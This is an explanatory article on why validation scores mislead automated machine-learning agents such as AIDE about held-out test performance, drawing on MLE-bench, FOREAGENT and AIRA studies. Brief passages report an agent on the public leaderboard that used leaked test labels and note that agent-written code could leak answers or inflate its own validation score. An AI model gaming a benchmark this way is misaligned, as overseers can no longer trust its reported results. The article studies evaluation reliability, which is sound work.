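# The validation-test gap in automated machine learning: why local scores mislead about performance on held-out data

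## How automated systems score and choose machine-learning solutions

Automated machine learning uses software to build predictive models with little human work on each one. The software produces many candidate solutions to a problem, scores each on examples whose answers are already known, and keeps the one with the best score. Older systems took their candidates from a menu of model types and settings that engineers had drawn up in advance. Newer systems are AI agents, which are large language models that write and run code, and their candidates are whole programs. Both choose by the validation score, which is a solution's score on data held back from training. The test score is the same solution's score on separate data that played no part in building or choosing it. The two scores often differ, and the difference is called the validation-test gap.

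### Training, validation and test data

Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit a set of labelled examples, the training data. The model's accuracy on those examples is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, because a flexible enough model can memorise the training data. Engineers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and score the model on those. The examples they use to compare models or tune settings are called validation data. They also set aside test data, which they don't use until every choice is final, because the model that scores best on the validation data may have done so partly by luck.

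The simplest arrangement is a single holdout. With 10,000 labelled examples, an engineer might train on 8,000 and validate on the other 2,000. This requires one training run, but the score depends on which examples are chosen for validation, and with a small dataset it can vary a lot from one split to another.

In k-fold cross-validation the engineer divides the examples into k equal parts (folds) and trains k times, each time leaving out a different fold and scoring the model on it. The result is the average

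CV = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₖ) / k,

where Sᵢ is the score on fold i of the model trained on all the other folds. With k = 5, each model still trains on 8,000 examples, but all 10,000 now serve once for validation. The price is five training runs instead of one. It is also a little unclear what the number describes. Five-fold cross-validation scores five slightly different models, and the one that finally goes into use may be a sixth, trained on everything, or an average of the five. The score belongs to the recipe and only indirectly to the finished model.

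### One cycle of a search agent

AIDE, an open-source agent from the company Weco AI, is the usual reference point for systems of the newer kind. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine-learning engineering as a search over programs. If h(s) is the score of program s, the agent is looking for

s* = argmax h(s),

the program with the highest score among all possible programs. In practice h is a validation measure such as accuracy. Whoever commissioned the work wants the program with the best test score, which is not quite what the formula maximises.

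In the first step of a run, drafting, the language model receives the task description and a short preview of the data, sketches a plan, and writes one Python program that trains a model, computes a validation score and saves predictions for the test cases. AIDE then executes the program. According to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), a second language model then reads the plan, the code and the printed output and writes a report. An attempt counts as functional if it ran and produced a score, and as buggy otherwise.

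The program and its score become a node in a tree, and the agent chooses its next step by a fixed rule. If the tree has fewer first drafts than planned, the agent writes another from scratch. If a buggy program has repair attempts left, the agent tries to fix it using the error log. Otherwise, it usually takes the working program with the best score and asks the language model for exactly one change, such as a different training algorithm, so that any difference in the score can be traced to that change. AIDE repeats this process until the budget runs out, then returns the program with the best score.

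Suppose an agent must write a program that tells diseased leaves from healthy ones in photographs. Its first draft scores 0.81 in validation. Its second crashes and, after one repair, scores 0.84. Starting from that program, the agent adds rotated copies of the training photographs and gets 0.86, then swaps in a larger network and gets 0.85. It starts the next change from the 0.86 program again, and if nothing beats that score, it submits that program's predictions. The agent has the test photographs but not their labels, so it couldn't tell if the 0.85 program were actually better on them.

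In this loop, the agent writes the code that scores its own programs. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) recasts AIDE as a greedy search that always works on the highest-scoring program so far, using mean five-fold cross-validation as the score. In this framework, the step that writes or modifies a program also defines how to score it, so two programs in the same search tree can have scores from different data splits. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate grading service that holds the validation labels, so the agent's code cannot leak the answers or inflate its own score. The system still selects the version with the highest validation performance at the end.

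### MLE-bench

Much of the evidence on how well this procedure works comes from a single benchmark. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench*, an offline test for AI agents, from 75 finished competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. They started with 5,673 completed competitions, excluded the community-run ones, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They rate 22 of the 75 as low in complexity (an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding training time), 38 as medium and 15 as high. The 22 low-complexity competitions also form MLE-bench Lite, which takes fewer resources to run. OpenAI, where the benchmark originated, listed a 30-competition version under "AI Self-Improvement" in its December 2025 documentation for the GPT-5.2-Codex model.

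In the standard MLE-bench setup, an agent has 24 hours per competition and submits a file of predictions, which a local grader compares with the hidden labels. Human entrants on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day to a public leaderboard and see a score each time. MLE-bench agents can use a server to check whether their file has a valid format, but the server returns no score, so they can judge their solutions only by their own validation scores.

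The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal on the competition's final leaderboard. The cut-offs follow Kaggle's rules and depend on the number of teams. With 1,000 teams or more, bronze requires finishing in the top 10% and silver in the top 5%, while gold goes to the first ten places plus one more for every 500 additional teams. With fewer than 250 teams, finishing in the top 40% is enough for bronze.

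Percentile rank, the main alternative to medal rate, is the share of human competitors whom the agent beats, averaged over competitions. Jiang and colleagues compute it as 100(1 − q), where q is the agent's quantile on the leaderboard, counted from the top, and *MLEvolve* (2026) calls it the "beat ratio". Percentile rank and medal rate can disagree sharply. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition on spotting cactuses in aerial photographs, where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. A submission at 0.99996 stands at the 87.7th percentile but wins no medal. In the same paper, one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9%) but had a mean percentile 10.4 points lower. Medal rate reflects the choice between two solutions only when a medal threshold falls between their scores.

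Agents' scores on this benchmark have risen fast. In October 2024, the best combination that Chan and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o1-preview model inside AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of competitions. The highest published medal rate now appears to be 78.2%, reported in *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In that system, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol took turns in a shared workspace for six hours per competition, and their mean percentile was 89.0. Claude Opus 5 alone won medals in 72.4% of competitions. Chen and colleagues report 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48, from one run at each time limit. The difference between 76.0% and 78.2% is less than two competitions, at 1.3 points each, and the two systems ran on different hardware with different time limits.

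The public leaderboard, which OpenAI maintains, is harder to interpret. In April 2026 the top entry scored 77.78%, but it was marked for known leakage because its developers had reported that their agent used leaked test labels. The best entries without the mark scored 61.33%. *Praxist* (2026) does not compare its own results with the leaderboard, on the grounds that the entries there follow different run conventions.

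### How MLE-bench made its test sets

Kaggle often keeps a competition's test labels private even after the competition ends, so for most of the benchmark's 75 competitions Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually 10% of it, and gave the agent the rest. They checked that a competition's example submission scored about the same on the original and new test sets. A handful of the competitions, including two on toxic online comments, have public test labels, and for these the benchmark uses the original test set.

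This limits what the benchmark can show about the validation-test gap. When the test set is a random tenth of a dataset and an agent splits its validation data at random from the other nine tenths, both sets are random samples from the same source. Chan and colleagues also admitted only competitions whose training and test data came from the same distribution, since they could not have rebuilt the test sets otherwise. Most of MLE-bench should therefore contain little distribution shift, and a large gap on one of these tasks probably has some other cause. Re-splitting the data can even make a task easier. OpenAI lists as a known fault that the new test set for a speech-recognition task does not keep its speakers separate from those in the training data, so a model may be tested on voices it has already trained on.

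Some tasks have a structured split between training and test data. In a fashion-recommendation task, the test set is the last seven days of purchases. A lung-disease task splits by patient, a smartphone-positioning task splits by date, and a whale-call task puts two days of recordings in the training set and two in the test set. In these tasks, an agent that validates on a random sample of its training data may be solving an easier problem than the one in the test.

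Setting aside part of a small dataset for testing also leaves very little to test on. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the sizes for ten of the tasks. One tabular competition has 100,000 test rows, but a birdsong competition has 64 test recordings and one on cleaning up scanned documents has 29 test images. With so few cases, the test score is noisy, and two equally good solutions can fall on opposite sides of a medal threshold. Human entrants were scored on the original test data, and *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that the rebuilt sets limit how exactly results can be compared with theirs.

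### Level and order

Write V(s) for the validation score of solution s and T(s) for its test score, with higher meaning better. The validation-test gap of s is

V(s) − T(s).

It concerns one solution and the level of its score. Toledo and colleagues call it the generalization gap. The selection gap concerns a choice among several solutions. If ŝ is the solution the system chose, the selection gap is

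max T(s) − T(ŝ),

the test score of the best solution available minus the test score of the chosen one. Only an experimenter who has the test labels can compute it, by picking the best test scorer in hindsight (oracle selection). What matters here is the order in which the validation scores rank the solutions, and above all whether they put the right one on top.

Level and order can fail separately. Take three invented solutions with the same validation scores and two different sets of test results:

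| Solution | Validation score | Test score, level wrong | Test score, order wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

When the level is wrong, every validation score is 0.08 too high, so a customer promised 0.92 would get 0.84. A is still the best of the three and the system picks it, so the selection gap is zero. When the order is wrong, the three gaps are 0.04, 0 and −0.04. The validation scores are right on average, but they rank the solutions exactly backwards. The system picks A, which scores 0.03 lower than C on the test data. If bronze requires 0.90, picking A instead of C loses a medal, whereas none of the three would have won one when the level was wrong.

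A little algebra shows when a wrong choice can happen. Suppose B is better than A on the test data but A wins in validation, so that V(A) > V(B). Subtracting the test scores from both sides and rearranging gives

[V(A) − T(A)] − [V(B) − T(B)] > T(B) − T(A).

Validation scores rank solution A above a better solution B only when A's validation-test gap exceeds B's by more than B's advantage in test score. A gap that all the candidates share doesn't affect their ranking, however large it is. When two solutions are nearly equal in quality, a tiny difference in their gaps can reverse their order, but choosing the worse one then lowers the test score only slightly.

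Chan and colleagues saw wrong choices of this sort when they gave GPT-4o inside AIDE 100 hours per competition and graded its current best attempt every hour. The number of medals sometimes fell as the run went on, which they attributed to AIDE's imperfect way of selecting its best attempt.

Validation and test scores can differ for four reasons. The first is chance, because a validation set is a finite sample on which some solutions score well partly by luck, and picking the highest score favours those solutions. The second is adaptive reuse, which means choosing what to try next from earlier scores on the same validation data. A long search of this kind can overfit to that data. The third is faulty or incomparable scoring, where bugs, leaked answers or mismatched splits make a score wrong or put two candidates on different scales. The fourth is distribution shift, where different processes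 produced the validation and test data, so even an accurate validation score may not hold on the test data.

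## How often the validation score picks the better of two solutions

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the solution with the higher validation score also has the higher test score. Random guessing would give 50%. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 72.2% across 18,438 pairs of agent-written programs. An agent that ran both programs and kept the one with the higher validation score would have kept the worse one in more than a quarter of the pairs. A language model that read the two programs and a report on the data, without running either program, picked the better one 61.5% of the time.

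### The pairs

Zheng and colleagues collected 1,329 working programs from runs of two agents, AIDE and AutoMind, on 26 MLE-bench tasks. AutoMind is a descendant of AIDE with an added library of expert knowledge. Removing duplicates and limiting the number of programs that used the most common methods left 895. Many of these are drafts from the middle of a search, so the pool contains both weak and strong programs. The researchers then paired each program with every other program for the same task and labelled each pair with the one that did better on the test set.

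The paper describes strict filtering of ambiguous pairs, but its counts suggest that the filter did little. The 895 programs allow 18,786 pairs within tasks, so the filter removed only 348 (1.9%), 196 of them from one task about the popularity of pet photographs. Most near-ties must still be in the corpus, where no method can do much better than chance on them and choosing the wrong solution makes almost no difference to the result. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), in which language models forecast which of two training runs will end with the lower loss, states its threshold. It scores only pairs whose final losses differ by more than 0.006, which keeps 129 of 144. A similar rule would probably have raised the 72.2%.

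The effective sample is also smaller than the number of pairs, because the pairs share programs. Each program appears in about 41 pairs, so one badly inflated validation score can cause dozens of pairs to be ranked wrongly. Eleven tasks with 50 programs each supply 73% of the corpus, while two tasks supply only three pairs each.

DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode reached the 61.5% accuracy, and GPT-5.1 reached 58.8%. Both models were given the task description, the two programs and the data report. To produce the report, GPT-5.1 wrote a script that computed statistics on the dataset, and a person checked that it had run without errors. GPT-5.1 then turned the output into prose, including warnings such as that only 8.5% of the examples were positive. Accuracy was 56.7% without any report and 56.8% with a report from an unrelated context, so the model made some use of facts about the data.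 Always choosing the more complex program gave 50.8%. Among tasks with at least 200 pairs, DeepSeek's accuracy ranged from 76.4% on matching patent phrases to 38.7% on a table of forest measurements.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones seem to be better at this. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five current models to predict how proposed changes to a program would affect its score on eight MLE-bench tasks. The models got the direction right for 69% (Kimi K3) to 82% (Claude Opus 5.5) of the changes. These figures are not directly comparable with 61.5%, because each prediction concerned a single change to a program whose current score the model could see, and the experimenters had requested half of the changes specifically to make the score worse.

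### From pairwise accuracy to a correlation

Under some assumptions, pairwise accuracy converts into the correlation between validation and test scores. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, give a proof for scores that are jointly normal:

c = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where c is the pairwise accuracy and r the correlation. To see where this comes from, draw two solutions independently from the same pool. Let W be the difference between their validation scores and U the difference between their test scores. Both differences average zero, and their correlation is still r. The validation scores rank the pair correctly when U and W have the same sign. For two such normal variables, a formula from 1899 gives the probability that both are positive as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). By symmetry they are both negative equally often, and adding the two cases gives the result.

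Solving for r with c = 0.722 gives

r = sin(0.222π) ≈ 0.64.

On this reading, the validation scores account for about 41% of the variance in the test scores. The language model's 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.35.

The correlation of 0.64 is a rough estimate, partly because the 72.2% accuracy pools 26 tasks. Suppose validation scores were useless in half of the pairs (50% accuracy) and nearly perfect in the other half (94.4%). The pooled accuracy would still be 72.2%, but the correlations in the two halves would be 0 and 0.98, which average 0.49. The more the tasks differ in this way, the further 0.64 lies above the average correlation within a task.

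Noise in the test scores, by contrast, tends to make validation scores look less accurate than they are. The 0.64 correlation is with measured test scores, which also come from finite samples. The birdsong competition, which contributes 1,221 pairs to the corpus, has only 64 test recordings. If measured test scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the solutions' true quality, and their errors were unrelated to the validation errors, then validation scores would have a correlation of 0.64/0.9 ≈ 0.71 with true quality. They would rank the truly better solution first in about 75% of pairs.

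The assumption of normality is also doubtful, because a pool that includes half-finished drafts probably has a long tail of bad programs. Pairs that match one of these with a good program are easy to rank. A search agent near the end of its run chooses among its few best programs, and pairwise accuracy on those is likely to be lower than the average over the whole pool.

### Chance, shift or overfitting

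Zheng and colleagues attribute the missing 27.8% to distribution shift and validation overfitting. They may be right for some tasks, but none of their experiments separates either cause from chance. A short calculation shows why that matters. Let each validation score be the solution's true quality plus a random error, and each test score the same true quality plus a separate error of the same typical size. The correlation between the two scores is then

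r = σ²_Q / (σ²_Q + σ²_E),

where σ_Q is the spread of true quality among the solutions and σ_E the spread of the errors. Setting r to 0.64 gives σ_E ≈ 0.75σ_Q. Random errors three quarters as large as the real differences between solutions would produce 72.2% with no shift and no overfitting at all.

Some evidence suggests that chance explains why the validation score sometimes picks the worse solution. Most MLE-bench tasks should contain little shift, because of how their test sets were made. Lee and colleagues also found a few pairs of programs that appeared more than once in the corpus with conflicting labels, because the two programs had finished in a different order on different occasions. The most likely reason is randomness in training, which makes the test scores themselves unstable.

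Still, chance probably doesn't fully explain errors that large on the tasks with big test sets. Another likely cause is that the scores were not comparable, since each program computes its own validation score on its own split. *AIRA_2* (2026) mentions bugs that inflate validation scores and software that misreads a program's output when extracting the score. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers the untested hypothesis that selection gets worse as the number of different validation methods in the pool grows. Either problem would lower pairwise accuracy even without shift or overfitting.

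Retraining every program several times with new random seeds and scoring them all on the same splits could separate these causes, because it would show how often a pair changes order by chance alone. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running, applies this idea to predictions of validation scores. It uses the variance between repeated runs to work out the error that an oracle that knew each experiment's true mean score would still make.

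A fixed reference solution can serve as a control when checking for overfitting. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, compares the validation-test gap of the agents' designs with that of the best-known designs on the same split. On a task about concrete buildings, the agents' gap was larger by 0.107 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187), but about half of that excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden cases. Overfitting could therefore explain only part of the excess, even with this control.

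### Whether 72.2% is a ceiling

Zheng and colleagues treat 72.2% as an upper bound for prediction. They argue that a model that only reads code cannot predict better than running the code does, so any accuracy above 72.2% would come from fitting noise. In support, they cite Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute for all possible programs.

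Running two solutions on validation data gives only a noisy measurement of which one will win on the test set. With a validation set of ten examples, the measured ranking would be close to random, and anyone who knew which methods usually suit such data could predict the winner more often. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such predictions, because it shows only that no procedure can be right about every program, which doesn't limit how often a guess about two particular training programs is right.

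Lee and colleagues derive the bound that does hold for methods that compare two solutions without running anything. The accuracy of such a method cannot exceed the average, over all pairs, of the probability that the likelier winner wins, given everything in the task description and the code. This average could be higher or lower than the accuracy of validation scores.

They also trained ForeCritic, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 of the corpus's pairs, each labelled with the test-set winner. It then picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs, compared with 72.2% for validation scores. When every task counts equally, its accuracy is 72.7%. ForeCritic had help that a search agent lacks, though, because all 26 tasks appeared in its training data. In about half of the 12,438 pairs, it had also seen both programs before in other pairs, so it could have learned that a given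 program does well on the test set. On the 501 pairs in which both programs were new, its accuracy was 71.5%. The sampling error is at least four points in either direction, so this result doesn't show whether ForeCritic ranks new programs better or worse than validation scores do. It does show that a model can learn from earlier test results to do about as well on new programs for the same tasks, without running them.

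### Combining a prediction with a measured score

If the language model and the validation score make different mistakes, using both might beat using either. Zheng and colleagues suggest as much when they write that the model's reasoning partly offsets the validation-test gap. Their comparison gives only the two totals, but the arithmetic is easy to do if the errors are independent:

| | Language model right | Language model wrong |
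|---|---|---|
| Validation score right | 44.4% | 27.8% |
| Validation score wrong | 17.1% | 10.7% |

The validation score and the language model agree in about 55% of pairs (both are right in 44.4% and both are wrong in 10.7%). When they agree, they are right about 81% of the time, so agreement is a useful sign that a choice is safe. In the 45% of pairs where they disagree, the validation score is right 62% of the time, so the best rule is still to follow it. Consulting the language model therefore doesn't change which solution is chosen, and accuracy stays at the validation score's 72.2%.

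Combining the validation score with the language model's choice can help only if the system uses the gap between scores and the model's confidence. Suppose two programs' validation scores are so close that the higher-scoring program has only a 55% chance of being better, while the language model picks the other program with a level of confidence at which it is right 70% of the time. If the two signals' errors are independent, the odds multiply, and the language model's choice has about a 66% chance of being better. A system that weighed score gaps and confidence this way would overrule the validation score only when the scores were close.

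The same normal model gives a rough estimate of how much combining the two signals could add. If they have correlations of 0.64 and 0.35 with the test score and their errors are independent, the best weighted combination has a correlation of about 0.68. This converts to a pairwise accuracy of 73.7%, only 1.5 points above the validation score alone. With ForeCritic's 71.5% accuracy on new programs in place of the code reader's 61.5%, the combination would reach about 77%. Both estimates are probably optimistic, because a program that overfits in a way its code doesn't reveal could make both signals wrong at once.

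### FOREAGENT

Zheng and colleagues instead use the language model to filter programs before running them. Their agent, FOREAGENT, is AIDE with a different improvement step. AIDE writes one modified program and runs it, while FOREAGENT writes ten and has the language model compare them in pairs. A preference counts only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7. FOREAGENT then runs the top-ranked program and uses its validation score to guide the rest of the search.

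They ran both agents on five scientific tasks, three times each, with a limit of 12 hours. The results are mean percentile ranks, written as fractions:

| Task | AIDE | FOREAGENT |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of mRNA vaccines | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Icebergs in radar images | 0.475 | 0.531 |
| Pressure in a ventilator | 0.308 | 0.295 |
| Cactuses in aerial photographs | 0.698 | 0.877 |
| Cancer in tissue images | 0.992 | 0.992 |
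| Mean | 0.695 | 0.739 |

The paper's headline gain of 6% is the relative increase in the mean, which rose by 4.4 percentage points. About four fifths of that came from the cactus task, where 150 teams share a perfect score and a submission just short of perfect ranks at 0.877. A very small improvement in score could therefore account for the jump in rank. On the iceberg task, the difference of 0.056 is well within the variation between runs. The gain in speed is more convincing. FOREAGENT reached its best results in about a sixth of the time.

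In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues report that changes meant to improve a program raised its test score 30.4% of the time for AIDE and 53.5% of the time for FOREAGENT. They take AIDE's low rate as a sign that validation scores mislead the agent from step to step, and they credit FOREAGENT's language model with filtering out programs that score well in validation but have flawed logic. Their other numbers don't fit this explanation well. Validation and test scores moved in the same direction in 78.9% of AIDE's steps and 75.2% of FOREAGENT's, so validation was no more reliable with the filter than without it. The filter also acts before a program has a validation score.

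A simpler explanation is that FOREAGENT runs the most promising of ten proposals, while AIDE runs the only one it has. Lee and colleagues show that, when quality is normally distributed, the top-ranked of several candidates is on average r × e standard deviations better than an average candidate. Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and actual quality, and e is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. For ten draws e is 1.54, so a judge with a correlation of 0.35 gains about 0.54 standard deviations. If 30.4% of ordinary proposals are improvements, about 51% of the selected ones should be, which is close to the observed 53.5%. This explanation doesn't assume any change in how reliable the validation score is.

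How much the filter helps depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues ran FOREAGENT with three different judges on ten tasks, including the cactus task. Its mean score was 0.527 with the original language model, 0.607 with ForeCritic, and 0.472 with a fast model whose pairwise accuracy is only 56.0%. The ranking is as expected, but the means are hard to interpret because they use one run per task and combine metrics for which higher is better on seven tasks and lower is better on three.

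*MLE-World* trains a model on logs of about 497,000 program runs to predict what a program will print, including any error message and the validation score. The agent uses the prediction when the model is confident and runs the program when it is not. It also runs every program with a predicted score above the best so far, so that the final submission always has a measured score. On programs absent from the training data, the predicted validation score was within 5% of the real one 78.1% of the time. Using predictions saves computing time, but the model learns to predict validation scores, whereas ForeCritic learned from test results. Even perfect predictions would put the same pairs of programs in the wrong order as the real validation scores do.

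## What selecting by validation score costs a search agent

Toledo and colleagues measured how many medals a search agent loses by choosing the wrong final program. They took the programs their agents had already written and selected the final one by test score instead of validation score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, or two or three extra medals on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite. Redesigning the agent had raised the rate by less, from 39.6% to 47.7%. However, some of the gain from selecting by test score was luck that no selection method could have captured.

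### The agents and their runs

The experiments compared four agents. One was the team's own version of AIDE. The other three used a new set of prompts and memory rules, called AIRA, for drafting, repairing and improving programs, and they differed from each other in how they picked the next program to work on:

- The greedy agent kept AIDE's rule and always worked on the program with the best validation score.
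- The tree-search agent gave each program a priority, made up of the average score of the programs descended from it and a bonus that shrank with every visit. It therefore returned now and then to a neglected branch with lower scores.
- The evolutionary agent kept a population of fixed size, drew parents with probability proportional to their scores, sometimes merged two of them, and replaced the weakest members with the offspring.

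All four agents ran in AIRA-dojo, software the team built for such comparisons. A run lasted 24 hours on one GPU, and no single program could take more than four hours. With the language model DeepSeek R1, each agent had 20 runs per task, or 440 in all. A second set with OpenAI's o3 had 10 runs per task. Three runs are common on this benchmark, but Toledo and colleagues recommend at least 10, because with fewer the ranking of the agents can change by chance.

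The prompts told the language model to score every program by five-fold cross-validation. Every working program also saved its predictions for the test cases, so the researchers could later grade all of these programs, including those the agent had not selected.

### Apparent and actual medal rates

For AIDE, Toledo and colleagues plotted two medal rates over the 24 hours. The actual rate is the share of runs that would have won a medal if the search had stopped at that moment. The apparent rate is the share that would have won if their validation scores had been their test scores. The apparent rate kept rising to the end, while the actual rate levelled off and even dipped slightly.

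The rise in the apparent rate means little by itself. A run's best validation score can only go up, so the apparent rate cannot fall, even for an agent that produces only random variations. The actual rate is more informative because AIDE replaces its current best program only when another one beats it in validation. A flat actual rate therefore means that these replacements lost medals about as often as they won them, and a dip means that they lost more than they won.

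The gap between the two curves shows that validation scores overstate how good the programs are, and the flattening of the actual rate shows that the scores also make errors in ranking them. The overstatement is a little surprising, because five-fold cross-validation trains each model on only four fifths of the labelled data and so should slightly understate how good a program is.

The team also ran the agents for 90 hours, with 10 runs per task. AIDE's actual medal rate stayed flat. The tree-search agent improved until about hour 50 and then got worse, while the AIRA greedy agent peaked at about 53% and then declined too. At 24 hours the AIRA agents had a smaller gap between apparent and actual rates than AIDE, but by the end of the long runs their gap was about as large as AIDE's. Toledo and colleagues call this overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up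 by much of the same team, instead attributes the decline to inconsistent scoring.

### During the search or at the final choice

A search agent uses validation scores for two purposes. During the search they decide which program to modify next, and at the end they decide which one to submit. Toledo and colleagues separated the two by comparing three conditions:

1. **Validation throughout.** The agent searches and submits by validation score, as usual.
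2. **Test score for the final choice only.** The agent searches by validation score, and the researchers then pick the program with the best test score from the finished tree.
3. **Test score throughout.** The agent sees test scores from its first draft onwards, so it builds a different tree, and the program with the best test score is its submission.

Going from validation throughout to a final choice by test score shows what the last step costs. Any further gain from using test scores throughout is the cost of having steered the search by validation scores. The results with DeepSeek R1 were as follows:

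| Agent | Gain from test scores throughout (points of medal rate) | Part of it from the final choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIRA, tree search | 9.4 | all |
| AIRA, evolutionary | 12.4 | all |
| AIRA, greedy | 15.0 | more than 60% |
| AIDE, greedy | 16.6 | more than 60% |

For the tree-search and evolutionary agents, a better final choice improved results as much as using test scores throughout the search. Their trees already contained solutions as good as those that a search guided by test scores would have found, but the agents submitted others. For the greedy agents, the final choice accounts for most of the loss but not all. Since a better final choice added at most 13 points for any agent, guiding the search by validation scores must have lowered the AIRA greedy agent's result by between 2 and 6 points, and AIDE's by between about 4 and 7.

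A misleading score in the middle of a search wastes some steps, but the agent can still find a good program later, and the good programs it has already written stay in the tree. After the final choice, the agent has no more steps in which to recover. Greedy agents are more exposed during the search because they put all further work into a program with an inflated score until another program beats it, while tree-search and evolutionary agents spread their work over several programs.

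The "all" in the table is less exact than it looks. When Toledo and colleagues later ran the greedy agent with o3 on the same 22 tasks, 20 times each, the standard error of its medal rate was 1.5 points. The difference between two separate sets of runs of that size is uncertain by about four points either way, so steering by validation scores could have lowered the tree-search agent's medal rate by a few points without the comparison detecting it.

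The team didn't report a fourth combination, in which the agent uses test scores to guide its search and validation scores to choose its final submission. This would measure the benefit of better guidance during the search when the agent still has to choose its submission the usual way. The benefit might be small if the agent finds better programs but then fails to pick them.

### Submitting several solutions

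Toledo and colleagues also tried a partial remedy, which was to take the k programs with the highest validation scores and count the best test score among them. With three programs, the medal rate was about 10 points higher than with one. Choosing the best program from the entire tree gains 9 to 13 points, so the top three usually include one about as good for winning a medal as the best in the tree. Validation scores are evidently good enough to narrow a whole tree to a shortlist, but much less reliable for ranking the programs on it.

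For comparison, the researchers drew k programs at random from the tree and again counted only the best. The shortlist beat the random draw, by a larger margin for the tree-search and evolutionary agents than for the greedy ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the tree-search and evolutionary agents write more varied programs. Many programs in a greedy agent's tree are variations on a single one, so a random draw falls less far behind the shortlist.

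An agent can use this remedy only if the grader accepts more than one submission. The rules of Kaggle's Optiver contest on market volatility, as listed by the competition platform HeroX, let each team select up to two final submissions. MLE-bench grades one submission per attempt, so the medal rate for three submissions isn't comparable with the published rates. However, allowing each agent two submissions would arguably make for a fairer comparison with human teams that could enter two solutions.

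DrivenData, another host of such contests, goes further by considering every submission a team has made. The one with the best score on the private leaderboard counts automatically, according to a staff reply in DrivenData's *Which submission will be used for final evaluation?*

Outside competitions, most users need one model. A company could run three finalists on new cases and keep the best, but that amounts to collecting a second validation set, and in some fields the outcomes take months to arrive. It could also combine the three into a single solution by averaging their predictions, but the result may score lower than the best of the three.

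### Why oracle selection overstates the loss

One participant on the DrivenData forum considered the automatic rule a flaw. In a contest to predict a number, the participant wrote, a team could submit its prediction x and then x + 1, x + 2, x − 1 and x − 2. If the test values were slightly higher or lower than the training data suggested, one of these would score well, even though the team had learned nothing about the difference.

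Oracle selection has the same flaw, because it uses one test set both to choose a solution and to report its performance. Test scores are partly luck, just as validation scores are, so the highest one in a tree probably reflects luck as well as quality, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

To see what it does to the measured loss, let q(s) be the average score that solution s would get over many test sets drawn in the same way. Let T(s) be its score on the one test set available, and ŝ the solution that the agent submitted. The agent chose ŝ without seeing the test labels, so ŝ is as likely to be lucky as unlucky on the test set, and its test score is q(ŝ) on average. The average selection gap is then

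E[max T(s)] − q(ŝ) = (max q(s) − q(ŝ)) + (E[max T(s)] − max q(s)).

The first bracket on the right is the real loss, or how much worse the submitted solution is than the truly best one. A perfect selection rule would bring it to zero. The second bracket is luck, and no rule can recover any of it without the test labels. It cannot be negative, because the highest test score is at least as high as the test score of the truly best solution, which averages max q(s). It is larger when the test scores are noisier or the tree holds more candidates of similar quality.

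The effect on medals can be large. Suppose a tree contains three equally good programs, and each has a 30% chance of clearing the bronze threshold on a given test set. The agent wins a medal 30% of the time whichever one it submits. If the programs' results are independent, the oracle finds a medal 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time. The measured loss is 36 percentage points, even though none of the three was a better choice than the others. Submitting all three would also win a medal 66% of the time, so the benefit of a shortlist can come from luck too. In practice, programs tend to fail on the same difficult test cases, so their results are correlated and the effect is smaller.

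It is unknown how much of the 9 to 13 points comes from this kind of luck, but the share is probably not negligible, because the 22 tasks include the birdsong and scanned-document competitions, whose test sets are tiny. *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) also calls choosing by test loss an oracle, but a "weak" one that approximates the true oracle only if the test sample closely reflects the population.

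Luck also affects how the performance loss is divided between the search and the final choice. Both conditions that end with a choice by test score benefit from luck, so its effect largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other, but it remains in the comparison with the normal procedure, which measures the loss from the final choice. For the greedy agents, the true share of the final choice could therefore be below 60%. An opposing bias arises because an agent that sees test scores at every step can fit its programs to chance features of the test set, which makes the loss from guiding the search by validation scores look larger than it was.

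*OWE-Bench* shows that a measured loss can be mostly noise. The benchmark scores an agent on the last design it submits, but the experimenters also graded all the earlier ones. The best submission of a run beat the last one by 0.018 in reward on average. The difference was 0.022 on a computer-aided design task and 0.008 on the concrete buildings task. After an adjustment for noise in the grading, a difference of only about 0.003 remained.

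*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a statistical method for computing valid confidence intervals for the candidate that scored best. It works even when the candidates' errors depend on each other, as they do when all the programs are scored on the same test cases. A cruder approach would be to split each test set in half, choose the best program on one half and report its score on the other. This would remove the upward bias, but using only half the data would lead to more mistakes in choosing the program.

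### The loss in newer agents

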